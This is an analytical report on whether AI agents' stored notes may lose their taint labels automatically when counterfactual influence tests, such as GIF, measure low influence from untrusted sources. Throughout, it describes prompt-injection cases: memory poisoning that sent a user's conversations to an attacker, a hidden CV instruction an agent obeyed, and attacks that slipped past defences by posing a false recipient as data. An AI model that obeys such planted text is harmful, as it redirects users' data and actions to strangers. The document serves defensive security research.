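# Whether passing a counterfactual influence test justifies removing the taint label from agent-written text

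## Taint labels, trusted release and the counterfactual test

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools to search the web, open files, send mail, and write notes to a memory that later sessions read. Some of what it reads comes from people its operator trusts and some comes from strangers. Security engineers therefore give each piece of text a taint label, a mark kept outside the text to record that untrusted or confidential sources may have shaped it. Notes the agent writes usually inherit the label, which can make much of its memory unusable. Several research groups have proposed measuring how much a source influenced a text, and some would remove the label automatically when the measured influence is low. In this report, clearing the label means removing it in this way, without changing the text.

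An agent that looks after a company's servers might read a trusted internal runbook (the staff's written instructions for routine work) and an untrusted public web page about backups, then store the note "Backups finish at 02:00; send the report to ops@company.example". A week later, a new session finds the note and has a report to send. May it treat the note as trusted?

How far the note can be trusted depends on where the hour and the address came from, and a reader cannot tell that from the wording. If both came from the runbook, the note deserves as much trust as the runbook. If the address came from the web page, a stranger has chosen where the company's reports go.

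*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes a similar failure in a real product, the ChatGPT app for macOS. Instructions hidden in a document or website could enter the app's "Memories" feature. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to an attacker's server by including them in the address of an invisible image.

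### How labels spread

The theory behind the labels dates back to *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976), which arranges security classes in a lattice. In a lattice, any two labels have a least upper bound, the lowest label at least as restrictive as both. Military and government classification has the same structure, as Sandhu (1993) explains in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*.

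*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two short orders of labels for agents, one running from trusted up to untrusted and the other from public up to secret. Data may move up each order but not down. When a program combines several inputs, the output takes the most restrictive label among them. The same rule works with lists of permitted readers. If Ann, Bob and Cy may read one file and Bob, Cy and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cy may read a text that draws on both. Lists of possible writers are merged instead, because anyone who could have written to either file could have influenced the result.

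In the example, the runbook is trusted and, because it is internal, secret. The web page is untrusted and public. The note is therefore labeled untrusted and secret, which is more restrictive than either source's label.

Ordinary software outside the model, the trusted monitor, assigns these labels, carries them along and checks them before the agent acts, without judging content. In the design of *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), the monitor labels data only by the channel it arrived on, so an attacker who controls the words of a web page still cannot forge its origin. The label therefore doesn't show whether the data is true. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that an untrusted memory may be accurate and an internal one wrong. The web page in the example may well give the right address.

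The label also has to follow influence that doesn't show in the text. Suppose the page only prompted the agent to write a note, and every word of the note came from the runbook. *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that persist across queries, gives model output the restrictions of both its direct inputs and the context that caused the step to run, so the note would still be untrusted.

These rules are harsh when applied to a language model. A conventional program's code shows which inputs can reach which output, but a model mixes everything in its context (the text available to it when it answers). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that for now the monitor can only assume every source contributed. In the simplest agent that Costa and colleagues describe, the whole conversation has one label, which each new message can only leave unchanged or make more restrictive. The conversation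 is still trusted after the agent reads the runbook, but once it reads the web page, the conversation becomes untrusted, as does every reply, tool call and note that follows. Costa and colleagues' example policy allows consequential actions, such as sending mail, only on trusted data, so the agent cannot send the report.

This spread is called label creep, a term that *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) takes from the survey *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003). Memory can extend it across sessions. According to *MemLineage* (2026), the planner of Costa and colleagues drops its labels when a run ends. *MemLineage* instead attaches the label to the stored entry so that it survives into later sessions. Dropping the label would erase the record of the entry's untrusted origin without any trusted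 decision to do so, but keeping it makes any later session that reads the entry untrusted too.

*AgentKernel* (2026) calls labelling by whole session sound (it never misses a real influence) but unusable, because a single web excerpt taints everything in the session's memory. The paper instead labels each memory item separately. This requires working out which source passages support each item, and an attacker can write text designed to obscure those links.

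The share of taint labels that are undeserved is harder to estimate than the complaints suggest. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined places where open-source programs call a language model, drawn from 2,103 families of repositories, and found that 12 to 14 percent of the inputs did not reach the output. By that measure, the great majority of labels were right. But programmers had deliberately placed all of these inputs in prompts. An agent that opens ten search results and uses one probably picks up a larger share of undeserved labels, and each of those labels spreads to everything made from the text that carries it.

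### Leaked secrets and planted instructions

The note's label combines confidentiality, which is about keeping secrets from people who should not see them, and integrity, which is about keeping untrusted data out of places that others rely on. Each has its own authorised exception. Declassification means deliberately letting people see confidential information that they otherwise could not. Endorsement means deliberately treating information from an untrusted source as trusted, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that this should be for a defined purpose.

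Removing the taint label from a note influenced by a web page is strictly endorsement, though people often call it "declassifying" the note. The page is public, so the note can't leak a secret from it, but the page may have affected what the note says. Posting the note on a public forum would require declassification, because the note reveals when the company's backups finish.

A mistaken declassification leaks a secret. The leak can't be undone once an outsider reads the text, but the damage is limited to what the text reveals. A mistaken endorsement plants an instruction in a note. It does no harm until a later session acts on the note, so there is still time to catch it. After that, the harm can recur every time the agent reads the note, with whatever powers the agent then has. A small error can also do more damage in endorsement than in declassification. Leaking one character of a long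 password reveals little, but changing one character of an email address can send every report to the wrong person.

Costa and colleagues do take into account how much information untrusted text can pass on when they protect integrity. Their planner can have an isolated model answer a yes-or-no question about the text, and a policy may then accept the answer in a consequential action, because the text controls only one bit and the designer knows in advance what that bit can decide. A free-text note has no such limit, and their scheme still bars it from places that require trusted data.

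*The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies* (Broberg, van Delft and Sands, 2015) distinguishes relabelling, which replaces the label on the data itself, from copying release, which makes a copy under a less restrictive label and leaves the original restricted. Clearing a taint label is relabelling. An operator who instead releases a copy and later regrets it can delete the copy and still have the restricted original.

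### Noninterference

The strictest standard for keeping sources apart is noninterference, which requires that no change in the untrusted (or secret) input changes the protected output. Broberg and colleagues describe it as a comparison of two runs of a program. If both runs have the same public inputs, their public outputs must match, even if the secrets differ. The note meets this standard only if, with the runbook and the task held fixed, the agent would write the same note whatever web page replaced the one it read.

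"Any" is a demanding word here. It covers pages that the agent never saw, including whatever an attacker might write next week.

Useful programs often fail this standard. In *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of a password checker, which has to reveal something about the password when it rejects a guess. Language models fail the standard far more broadly, because any token (a word or fragment of one) may weakly affect any later token. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) therefore consider it too strong for agents. Costa and colleagues settle for a weaker property, which stops protected data from flowing directly into an output but ignores what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's tool calls. Models also choose words partly at random, so two runs can differ when nothing has changed. A probabilistic version of the definition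 therefore compares the distributions of outputs.

### The test, step by step

A counterfactual influence test also compares two runs, but it tries only one or a few changes to the source instead of every possible change.

The tester first chooses the source to remove, here the web page. If a second untrusted page contains the same address, removing only the first will change nothing, so it may be safer to remove all the untrusted material at once.

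Next the tester removes or replaces the source. *CausalArmor* (2026), a defence against malicious instructions hidden in data, removes one component of the context at a time. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) replaces the text that came before the output. Štorek and colleagues instead keep the words and slightly change the numbers that represent them inside the model. This measures sensitivity to small changes in the page but shows little about the effect of a very different page.

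The model then runs again without the page, either to write a new note or to score the old one by computing how probable the same words would have been. Scoring is tidier because it avoids comparing two differently worded notes. Writing a new note requires several runs to average out chance. *AgentSentry* (2026) replays the agent under four conditions, combining the real or a masked user request with the original or a sanitised version of the material the agent received, and it can repeat each condition.

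The comparison itself can be one line of arithmetic. With scoring, as in *CausalArmor*, it is

Δ = log P(note | runbook and page) − log P(note | runbook alone).

Suppose the model gives the note a probability of 0.020 with the page and 0.018 without it. The difference in log-probability is about 0.105 nats (natural-log units), or roughly 0.005 per token for a 20-token note. If the page had supplied the address, the probability without the page would normally be far smaller and Δ far larger.

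Other comparison methods can be nearly useless. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests* reports an experiment in which one role's private reasoning was either visible to a second role or masked from it. Random strings planted in the private text never appeared in the output, even when the second role could see them, apparently because the models avoided repeating nonsense. Counting shared word sequences gave 64 percent without the mask and 54 percent with it. The likelihood comparison separated the two conditions more clearly, registering influence at 54.4 percent without the mask and 13.6 percent with it, though the masked rate was still well above zero.

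The last part of the test is a threshold, and the note passes if the difference stays below it. A threshold of zero is impractical because even harmless text can influence the output. In a hiring example from Štorek and colleagues, an applicant's CV contained a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate, and the agent obeyed. They estimated that 82 bits flowed into the recommendation from that instruction, 27 from the employer's own criteria, and 16 from the remaining neutral text. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold above the score for harmless text, and Siddiqui and colleagues found their results very sensitive to the threshold they chose.

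Researchers built several of these tests to catch attacks at the moment of action, not to clear labels. *CausalArmor* looks for an untrusted passage that outweighs the user's request as the reason for a tool call. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests whether the call would still be justified if untrusted material could supply evidence and parameters but had no further control. A mail address from a web page might pass that test as an ordinary parameter, even though such an address is the main concern in the stored note. These defences stop an action when a test is failed, whereas a proposal to clear labels uses a pass to lift a restriction that would otherwise last as long as the note.

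### Three answers for the note

One answer is to clear the label when the text passes the test. The definition of taint in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) supports this, because taint passes to a new text only if the source's content causally contributes to it, by reappearing there or by steering the decision to write it. Under that definition, a note that the page did not shape was never tainted, so clearing its label corrects an error. Xu and colleagues also drop labels based on measurements, but they measure the model's attention (how strongly it draws on each part of its input) instead of removing the source. They calibrate their tool to miss, on average, no more than a chosen share of true flows, such as 1 percent, provided that new cases resemble the ones used for calibration.

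Others hold that only a trusted decision can lower the label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists removal and perturbation among promising ways to measure influence, but requires a policy to authorise any relaxation. In *PerMIT* (2026), the system displays untrusted memory to the user and, only if the user confirms it, copies the displayed text into a new trusted block. The original stays untrusted. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* requires more than one independent trusted party before raising an item's standing. A related rule, robust declassification, is meant to stop an attacker from influencing the release decision.

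The remaining option is to discard the tainted note and have the model write a new one from trusted sources only. Siddiqui and colleagues use an influence test to decide which sources the model can do without, then run the model again on the rest and return only the new text. The server agent would run again with only the runbook. If the runbook gives an address for the report, the new note can include it. If it gives none and the model makes one up, the note is wrong, but the web page did not cause the error.

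## The case for clearing a label when no influence is measured

The argument for clearing the label on the server agent's note starts from what the label means. The note is untrusted because the web page may have shaped the wording, the hour or the address. If a test could establish that the page shaped none of these, the reason for the label would disappear. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

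1. A taint label records that an untrusted source may have influenced a text.
2. A counterfactual influence test can establish whether the source did influence it.
3. If the source had no influence, the label is inaccurate.
4. Removing an inaccurate label releases nothing, because the text contains nothing from the source.

Software can therefore clear the label without asking anyone. Endorsement needs a trusted decision because it means choosing to rely on a stranger's words. If the hour and the address both came from the runbook, nobody is relying on the stranger, and the operator already trusts the staff who wrote the runbook.

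The same reasoning applies to secrets. Štorek and colleagues give the example of an agent that turns a user's private notes into a public Reddit comment. The comment includes a neighbour's name from the notes but not a home address. Their method measures no flow from the address to the comment, whereas an attention-based method assigns the address a 9 percent share. A label that blocked the comment because of the address would be protecting information the comment doesn't contain.

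The case for clearing a label requires reading "may have influenced" as a cautious guess about influence, which better evidence can overturn. *Ghost in the Agent* supports this reading, since its definition of taint requires a causal contribution. If the label instead means only that the agent had the page in view, it is accurate whatever a test finds, and removing it deletes a true record. Defenders of clearing can also point out that monitors track exposure mainly because they have had no way to observe influence inside the model.

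There is also a practical reason to clear the label. Štorek and colleagues point out that label creep blocks useful information and makes agents worse at their tasks. *CausalArmor* makes a related criticism of defences that clean or check every input, which cause delays and failed tasks even though most real sessions contain no attack.

Experiments in *AgentSentry* show how much a defence can disrupt harmless tasks. A defence that restricted the agent to a preselected list of tools interfered with 96 percent of harmless tasks on the model Qwen3-Max, and the share of tasks completed fell from 86 percent to 6 percent. Measuring influence first can make a defence more selective. AgentSentry disturbed 21 of 36 harmless tasks when it cleaned untrusted material wherever it found apparent instructions, but 6 when it intervened only after its influence tests raised an alarm.

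A stronger version of the practical premise is that operators will switch off labels that get in their way, leaving the agent with no protection. This prediction is plausible, but these experiments did not test it because they measured only agents.

### Geometric Information Flow

The case depends mainly on the premise that a test can establish whether a source had influence. The most mathematical version of such a test is Geometric Information Flow (GIF), which Štorek and colleagues published in June 2026.

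A language model turns each token of the prompt into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. It uses all the embeddings to compute an internal state, and from that state it computes a probability for every possible next token. GIF measures the influence of a span (a run of neighbouring tokens, such as one sentence of the web page) by how much these probabilities would change if the span's embeddings contained a little random noise and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. The more the probabilities would change, the more information flows from the span to the output.

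The noise U follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with variance τ in every direction. Štorek and colleagues define the flow as the mutual information I(U; Y) between the noise and the next token Y, which is how much an observer would learn about the noise from seeing the token. The flow is zero exactly when the token is independent of the noise.

Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for a large model, because it requires averaging the model's output over every possible value of the noise. GIF therefore approximates the model near the current prompt, using three ingredients:

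- J, the Jacobian, holds the rate at which each number in the internal state changes as each number in the span's embeddings changes.
- W is the matrix that converts the internal state into a score for each possible token.
- F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the list of next-token probabilities. It measures how far a change in the scores moves those probabilities.

Together they give a matrix that connects changes in the span to changes in the output:

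M = Jᵀ Wᵀ F W J.

For a small change u in the span, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new next-token distributions is about ½ uᵀMu. This divergence is a standard measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart.

The last step replaces the model with a Gaussian channel, a simple system that multiplies its input by a matrix and adds Gaussian noise. Štorek and colleagues choose the matrix so that small changes to the input are as visible at the channel's output as they are in the model's. The information that passes through such a channel has a known formula:

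GIF = ½ log det(I + τM) = ½ Σ log(1 + τλᵢ).

I is the identity matrix, and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of M. Each eigenvalue measures how sensitive the output is to one independent direction of change in the span. If τ is 0.1 and the only nonzero eigenvalues are 30 and 10, the score is ½(log₂ 4 + log₂ 2), or 1.5 bits. If the output did not respond to the span in any direction, every eigenvalue would be zero and so would the score.

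The 82, 27 and 16 bits in the hiring example are scores of this kind. The employer required five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. The applicant had two years of JavaScript and some Python, yet the agent recommended the applicant at the $200,000 salary named in the hidden instruction. That instruction accounts for 82 bits, about two thirds of the total. The scores depend on the chosen noise scale τ, so they are not a count of facts copied from the CV. They are most useful for comparing parts of one prompt.

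Computing even the approximation in full takes one backward pass through the model for each number in the internal state, or 5,376 passes for Gemma 4 31B. Štorek and colleagues instead use random probes to estimate the sum of the eigenvalues. That sum multiplied by τ/2 is an upper bound on the Gaussian-channel score in natural-log units.

When checked against exact values for 150 output tokens, the estimates put the source tokens in nearly the right order even at the setting that used the least compute, with a rank correlation of 0.957. The sizes of the scores were much less accurate, with a relative error of 63 percent at that setting and 36 percent at the setting that used the most compute. The order is enough for finding the most suspicious passages, but the size matters for clearing a label because the score is compared with a fixed threshold.

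### How well GIF finds influential text

Štorek and colleagues ran agents built on six open-weight models through three benchmarks. The models were Qwen 3 (8B, 14B and 32B), Gemma 4 31B, and GPT-OSS (20B and 120B). AgentDojo and MSB plant malicious instructions in material the agent reads, while AgentDAM tests whether a browsing agent leaks private information.

For each action, they took the source tokens with the highest GIF scores and calculated what share belonged to the planted instructions or the private data. That share should be higher in runs where the agent broke the rules. They summarised the results as AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen run where the agent broke the rules ranks above a randomly chosen run where it didn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models, using the top 50 tokens.

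| Method | AgentDojo | MSB | AgentDAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Gradient of the chosen token's score only | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| RTBAS (attention) | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

GIF clearly beats attention. Its advantage over the simpler gradient method is small here, so much of its success may come from using gradients at all and less from the geometry of the whole output distribution. Štorek and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, identify the influential tokens. Over a pooled sample, GIF's average AUROC was 11.2 percent higher than GPT-5.5's, and its average cost was $15.98, compared with $147.90 for GPT-5.5.

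They describe GIF's recall as near-perfect even without a further judge. But their published results for that setting are ranking scores like those in the table, and the score on privacy leaks is 0.75, well short of perfect.

A bigger difficulty for the argument about clearing is that the benchmarks don't record which tokens influenced each action, as Štorek and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments show that high scores tend to fall on planted text when an attack works. They can't show how often a source with a low score had no influence, which anyone clearing a label needs to know.

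One case tested with GIF shows why low or moderate scores need care. A planted instruction told an agent to send the body of someone's email to an attacker's address. The agent wrote to that address but sent different content, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. GIF detected influence that the benchmark missed, but it attributed only 31 percent of the measured information flow into the recipient's address to the planted instruction, even though the address came from that instruction. A rule that cleared any text with less than half its measured flow from untrusted sources would have cleared the attacker's address.

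In GIF, a separate language model makes the final decision, rather than a score. For each proposed action, GIF gives this model, which Štorek and colleagues call a declassifier, the user's task, the action, and the one to three source spans with the most influence, which it highlights. The declassifier then allows or denies the action. They include it because influence isn't necessarily harmful. An agent booking a flight should be influenced by the airline's timetable, and a user's request may require the agent to disclose a private detail.

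The arrangement works well as a filter. Across the models and measures tested, the declassifier performed 0.97 to 1.22 times as well as the same model reading the entire run. On AgentDojo and MSB, showing it a single span cut token use by 63 to 73 percent. With three spans, the small Qwen 3 8B matched GPT-5.5 on those two benchmarks at less than one eightieth of the cost. The savings were smaller on AgentDAM, where the runs contained less irrelevant text.

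GIF shows the judge only the few highest-scoring spans as evidence. A low score therefore already has some effect on the decision about a single action, but the spans keep whatever labels they had.

Štorek and colleagues also found that influence can be measured with a different model from the one that ran the agent. Replacing GPT-OSS 120B with Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about 200 times smaller, changed the declassifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by at most 0.7 points. Operators who cannot see inside a commercial model might therefore be able to use the test. But using a substitute weakens the accuracy argument, which relies on a finding about what happened when the note was written. The score shows how the substitute would respond to the page, and the operator has to infer how the page affected the original model.

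### What the proof covers

Štorek and colleagues checked their mathematics in Lean 4, software that verifies every step of a proof. The central theorem is

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ), as τ approaches zero.

The true flow is at most the GIF score plus an error that shrinks faster than the noise scale. The theorem applies to one prompt, one span and one position in the output. It assumes that the model responds almost linearly to small enough changes, with an error no greater than a constant times the square of the change. It also assumes the accuracy of the random-probe estimate, which is taken from earlier work. Štorek and colleagues note that the proof establishes the mathematics under these assumptions and doesn't verify any deployed model.

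Within those limits, this guarantee is stronger than what most influence measures offer. But for the server note, we need to know whether the agent would have written the same thing with a different page or no page. Replacing the page changes its embeddings a lot, and the theorem doesn't cover the model's behaviour that far from the original prompt.

The formula shows how the two questions can have opposite answers. Suppose the page leads the model to assign a probability of 0.999 to the next token in the email address. If there are only two candidate tokens, the entries of F have size p(1 − p), which is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 when both tokens are equally likely. Because the page has made the model almost certain, a small disturbance to the page may barely move the probabilities. The GIF score can then be close to zero even though the model would have no source for that address without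 the page.

A score near zero can therefore mean either that the model ignored the page or that the page decided the answer. Telling these cases apart requires a larger change.

### Causal tests in run-time defences

Several defences make larger changes and then rerun the agent or rescore its action. They differ in what they remove and what they compare.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that runs the agent a second time with the same untrusted tool outputs, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. An agent doing the user's work should behave differently without the user's request. If the original run proposes a tool call similar to one from the second run, the call probably came from instructions in the tool outputs, and the defence stops the agent.

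A pass means the calls differ, so the pending call can go ahead. The untrusted material stays in the agent's context, including any malicious instructions the agent has ignored so far. Zhu and colleagues chose this design because stopping for every failed attack would interrupt harmless work.

On GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 16.06 percent to 0.24 percent. The share of tasks the agent completed while under attack fell from 69.08 percent to 58.78 percent. MELON raised nine false alarms in harmless tasks, all when the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source.

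MELON's method transfers poorly to stored notes because it compares tool calls and ignores most text. For an email, it compares the recipient but not the body. When Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON had missed, they found that 73 percent worked through the text of the agent's reply. Comparing the text as well raised the attack success rate in one test from 0.95 percent to 17.33 percent, because an agent that obeys the attacker in both runs may still word its replies differently.

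AgentSentry removes suspicious instructions from the untrusted material, keeps the user's request, and compares the action the agent then proposes with the pending one. The two replays with the request masked test whether those instructions can drive an action by themselves. The system also checks for gradual shifts over three successive steps and for actions that an earlier replay identified as the attacker's aim. The pending action and the agent's context continue unchanged unless the system raises an alarm, in which case the agent continues from the cleaned material.

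None of 949 attacks succeeded on any of the three models tested. In a separate set of longer tasks, some involving poisoned memory, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded.

AgentSentry removes instructions but keeps facts, which limits what a pass can establish about the server note. If the web page just lists an address for backup reports, the address remains after cleaning, so the agent proposes the same action in both replays and the action passes, even though the page supplied the address. Of the 19 attacks in the paper that were designed to defeat AgentSentry and worked on an undefended agent, two got through this way, by presenting a false recipient as ordinary data.

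When the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or writing a file, CausalArmor has a smaller model score the action repeatedly, each time with either the user's request or one untrusted passage removed. At the default setting, if no passage had more influence than the user's request, the agent carries out the action with its context unchanged. Otherwise, the system cleans the offending passage, hides the agent's earlier reasoning and has the agent choose again.

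So a passage can have a good deal of influence and still pass. If removing the request lowers the log-probability of the action by 0.9 per token and removing the web page lowers it by 0.6, the action goes ahead. That may be a reasonable rule for spotting a hijacked agent, but it doesn't test whether the page had any influence.

*CausalArmor* reports that its defence brought attack success close to zero in experiments. *AgentSentry* tested the defence on other models and found that about 12 percent of attacks succeeded and that the defence intervened in 45 to 66 percent of harmless tasks. *CausalArmor* recommends using the method as one layer among several, with user confirmation for high-risk actions.

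NeuroTaint, the auditing system in *Ghost in the Agent*, comes closest to addressing the question about the note. It searches records of an agent's runs for paths from untrusted sources to sensitive actions. It first checks whether the action contains the source's content, including paraphrases. If not, it replaces the source with a neutral placeholder, such as a message saying there were no search results, and has a judge model assess whether the agent would still have taken the action.

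NeuroTaint's judge outputs a yes or no and a self-reported confidence level, which nobody has calibrated against real outcomes. It predicts the agent's behavior, whereas MELON and AgentSentry rerun the agent. If the judge outputs yes, NeuroTaint raises no alert about the action being judged.

On TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios built by the same researchers, NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 cases in which a source was supposed to reach or influence an action, with a precision of 0.921. Its F1 score was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for the system of Costa and colleagues. But the researchers labelled each case by how they had designed it, and, as with GIF's benchmarks, there is no independent record of what influenced the model.

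### Allowing one action and clearing stored text

In MELON, AgentSentry and CausalArmor, passing the test lets one pending action go ahead. In NeuroTaint, it leaves one recorded action unflagged. None of the four then marks the untrusted material, or a note made from it, as trusted for the future. NeuroTaint instead stores the taint label with the memory entry, restores it when a later session retrieves the entry, and tests again whenever that session takes a sensitive action.

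Clearing the server note's label would have much wider effects. A test run when the agent acts can take into account the action's recipient, its contents and the request it is meant to serve, but only the note is available when the agent writes it. Once the label is gone, the monitor will treat the note as trusted whenever a later session uses it, whether to answer a question about backup times, email the report, change the schedule or write another note.

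A defender of clearing can reasonably reply that whether the page influenced the note is a fact about the past, which no later use can change. If the page truly had no influence, every later use of the note is as safe as it would have been had the agent never opened the page. Clearing the note for one purpose but not for another would then make no sense.

The reply is correct for zero influence. But every practical test has a threshold above zero, and how much influence is acceptable below it depends on the use. Suppose the runbook lists two addresses, one for the operations team and one for an outside contractor, and the page makes the agent slightly more likely to choose the contractor's. If an agent in a later session uses the note only to look up the hour of the backup, this influence does no harm. If it uses the note to send the report, the same small influence may determine who receives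 it. An action-time test could account for that difference, while a single decision to clear the label has to cover both uses.

Testing a note at every use adds expense and delay. MELON roughly doubles the price of running an agent through a commercial model. On harmless tasks, AgentSentry raised the average number of model calls from 4.49 to 8.04 and the average time from 17 to 38 seconds. An operator who clears the label runs one test, when the agent writes the note, and later sessions can read it without delay. This could save a lot of time and money if the agent consults the note hundreds of times.

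But the success rates of these defences can't be carried over to that single test, because they measure how often a bad action got through, mostly by comparing tool calls, and not how often a note that passed was free of untrusted influence. Siddiqui and colleagues come closer to the proposal. Their system uses measured influence to give a text a less restrictive label, but it first regenerates the text from the sources it keeps.

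## The case for requiring a trusted decision

Information-flow researchers accept that useful programs sometimes have to lower a label, but they would object to clearing the server agent's note automatically. The test computes its verdict partly from a web page that a stranger wrote, so the stranger has some say in the company's decision to trust the note.

### Four questions about a release

In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands (2009) sort the many definitions of safe release by what information the program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. A policy might release only part of a card number (what), or release a document only after the buyer has paid (when). "Where" can mean a line of code or a step between two security levels, and Broberg and colleagues object that these two meanings have little in common.

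A policy can limit how much information is released without settling who chooses which information. In an example from Sabelfeld and Sands, a shop's policy allows it to reveal at most four digits of a customer's card number with each purchase. An attacker who can pick the digits asks for different ones each time and has all sixteen after four purchases.

For the server agent's note, the first, third and fourth questions are easy to answer, and the dispute is over who controls the release. The system would release the whole note, including the address, at the point where the agent saves it, once the influence score falls below the threshold.

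Sabelfeld and Sands also propose four principles as sanity checks on any definition of safe release:

- Semantic consistency: replacing a program with an equivalent one should not change whether it counts as secure.
- Conservativity: the definition should be a weakening of noninterference.
- Monotonicity of release: marking more information for release should never turn a secure program into an insecure one.
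- Non-occlusion: a permitted release should not hide a different leak.

They wrote these principles for definitions of security, and an influence test is a measurement, but two of the principles still expose weak points in such tests. Tests that look inside the model, such as GIF and attention-based methods, can fail semantic consistency. Two models could answer every prompt identically but differ internally, so the system might clear a note written by one and keep the label on the same note written by the other. Non-occlusion matters when a note has one label for several sources. If the system clears that label because the first web page had no influence, it also hides whatever the second page contributed.

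### Robust declassification

An attacker who can't read a secret may still be able to choose which secret a program gives away. Robust declassification is the condition that rules this out. Let P(s, a) be everything the public can observe when the secret input is s and the attacker's input is a. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, compare four runs, using two secrets and two attacks. In slightly simplified form, they require that

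if P(s₁, a₁) = P(s₂, a₁), then P(s₁, a₂) = P(s₂, a₂).

If an attacker can't distinguish two secrets with one attack, they can't distinguish them with any other. The attacker may learn whatever the program was meant to release, but can't learn more by choosing a cleverer input.

This program breaks the condition:

```
choice := read(web_page)
if choice = 1 then post(declassify(backup_hour))
else post(declassify(admin_password))
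```

Suppose the backup hour is 02:00 in two possible worlds, but the password differs between them. The public sees the same post in both worlds if the stranger writes 1 on the page, and different posts if the stranger writes 2. A programmer approved both declassifications, but the stranger chooses which one happens.

### Transparent endorsement

Cecchetti and colleagues added a matching condition for endorsement. It concerns a less obvious danger, in which someone writes data they cannot read.

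Their example is a sealed-bid auction. Alice submits a secret bid, and Bob's software may compute with it as long as the result stays equally secret. Bob never sees the number, but he can still do this:

```
bob_bid := alice_bid + 1
accept(endorse(bob_bid))
```

Bob wins every time, by the smallest possible margin. The auctioneer wrongly endorses a bid as Bob's own choice when it may contain information that Bob couldn't have had.

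Let T(s, a) be everything that happens to trusted data, again with secret s and attack a. Transparent endorsement requires that

if T(s₁, a₁) = T(s₁, a₂), then T(s₂, a₁) = T(s₂, a₂).

If two attacks have the same effect on trusted data under one secret, they must have the same effect under any other. Bob's program fails this requirement. When Alice bids 100, the attacks "bid one more than Alice" and "bid 101" both produce a trusted bid of 101, but when she bids 200, the first produces 201 and the second still produces 101.

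The full versions of both conditions exclude some uninformative inputs, such as an attack that gives the program the same value for every choice, from which the attacker learns nothing.

### Nonmalleable information flow

Each condition works alone only if the program never uses the other kind of exception. Robust declassification assumes that the program contains no endorsement, and transparent endorsement assumes that it contains no declassification. Programs that use both can leak in ways that neither exception would allow by itself, as in this example, which Cecchetti and colleagues adapt from earlier work by Wittbold and Johnson:

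```
x := random_bit()
send x to Helen
y := endorse(receive from Helen)
post(declassify(x XOR y))
```

Helen can read secrets that the public cannot. She sends a bit y, and the program posts x XOR y, where x is a random bit that is supposed to scramble what she sends. But she can leak a secret bit z by sending z XOR x as y. The program then posts x XOR z XOR x, which is z. Older checks for robust declassification accept this program because it endorses y before y affects the release.

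Nonmalleable information flow requires both conditions to hold throughout a run. It compares runs only up to points where the earlier exceptions had the same results, so that information already released or endorsed can legitimately affect later decisions. Cecchetti and colleagues took the name from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn one encrypted message into a related one without reading it.

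They also designed a small programming language whose compiler enforces the property by checking labels. Let ℓ′ be the data's present label, ℓ the new one, and pc the label of everything that influenced whether the program reached this line. An arrow to the right picks out the secrecy part of a label and an arrow to the left the integrity part. The symbol ⊑ means "may flow to", and ⊔ combines two labels into the more restrictive result. The main requirements are

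declassify: ℓ′→ ⊑ ℓ→ ⊔ Δ((ℓ′ ⊔ pc)←)

endorse: ℓ′← ⊑ ℓ← ⊔ ∇((ℓ′ ⊔ pc)→)

The function Δ maps an integrity level to the highest secrecy level from which data with that integrity may be declassified. The function ∇ maps a secrecy level to the lowest integrity that data at that level must have before it may be endorsed. So the more secret the data, the more trusted its sources must be before endorsement. Both operations also require pc ⊑ ℓ, which for endorsement means that the decision to endorse must be at least as trustworthy as the label being granted.

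The server agent's note is secret because of the runbook and untrusted because of the page. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that in their language, data that is both secret and untrusted can never affect anything outside that category, so under these rules nobody could endorse the note as it stands, even after careful review. The page might contain the instruction "send the report to whichever contractor the runbook names". The stranger doesn't know the contractor's name, but endorsing the note would let the stranger direct a company secret into trusted data. The operator could still endorse the page itself, which is public, before the agent combines it with the runbook.

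These results concern programs with exact rules. *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (Soloviev, Balliu and Guanciale, 2023) restates both conditions for deterministic systems and identifies subtleties in each, including a possible problem with how one version of robust declassification handles programs that never finish. A language model that chooses words at random fits neither framework directly. The conditions apply more naturally to the trusted monitor around the model, which is ordinary software and is where any taint label would be removed.

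### A stranger's say in the verdict

As a program, automatic clearing looks roughly like this:

```
score := influence(web_page, note)
if score < threshold then note := endorse(note)
```

Even if nothing here were secret, and the program therefore satisfied transparent endorsement, the compiler would still reject it. The score is untrusted because the web page is an input to it. The score determines whether the program reaches the endorse line, so pc is also untrusted there, and the requirement pc ⊑ ℓ fails.

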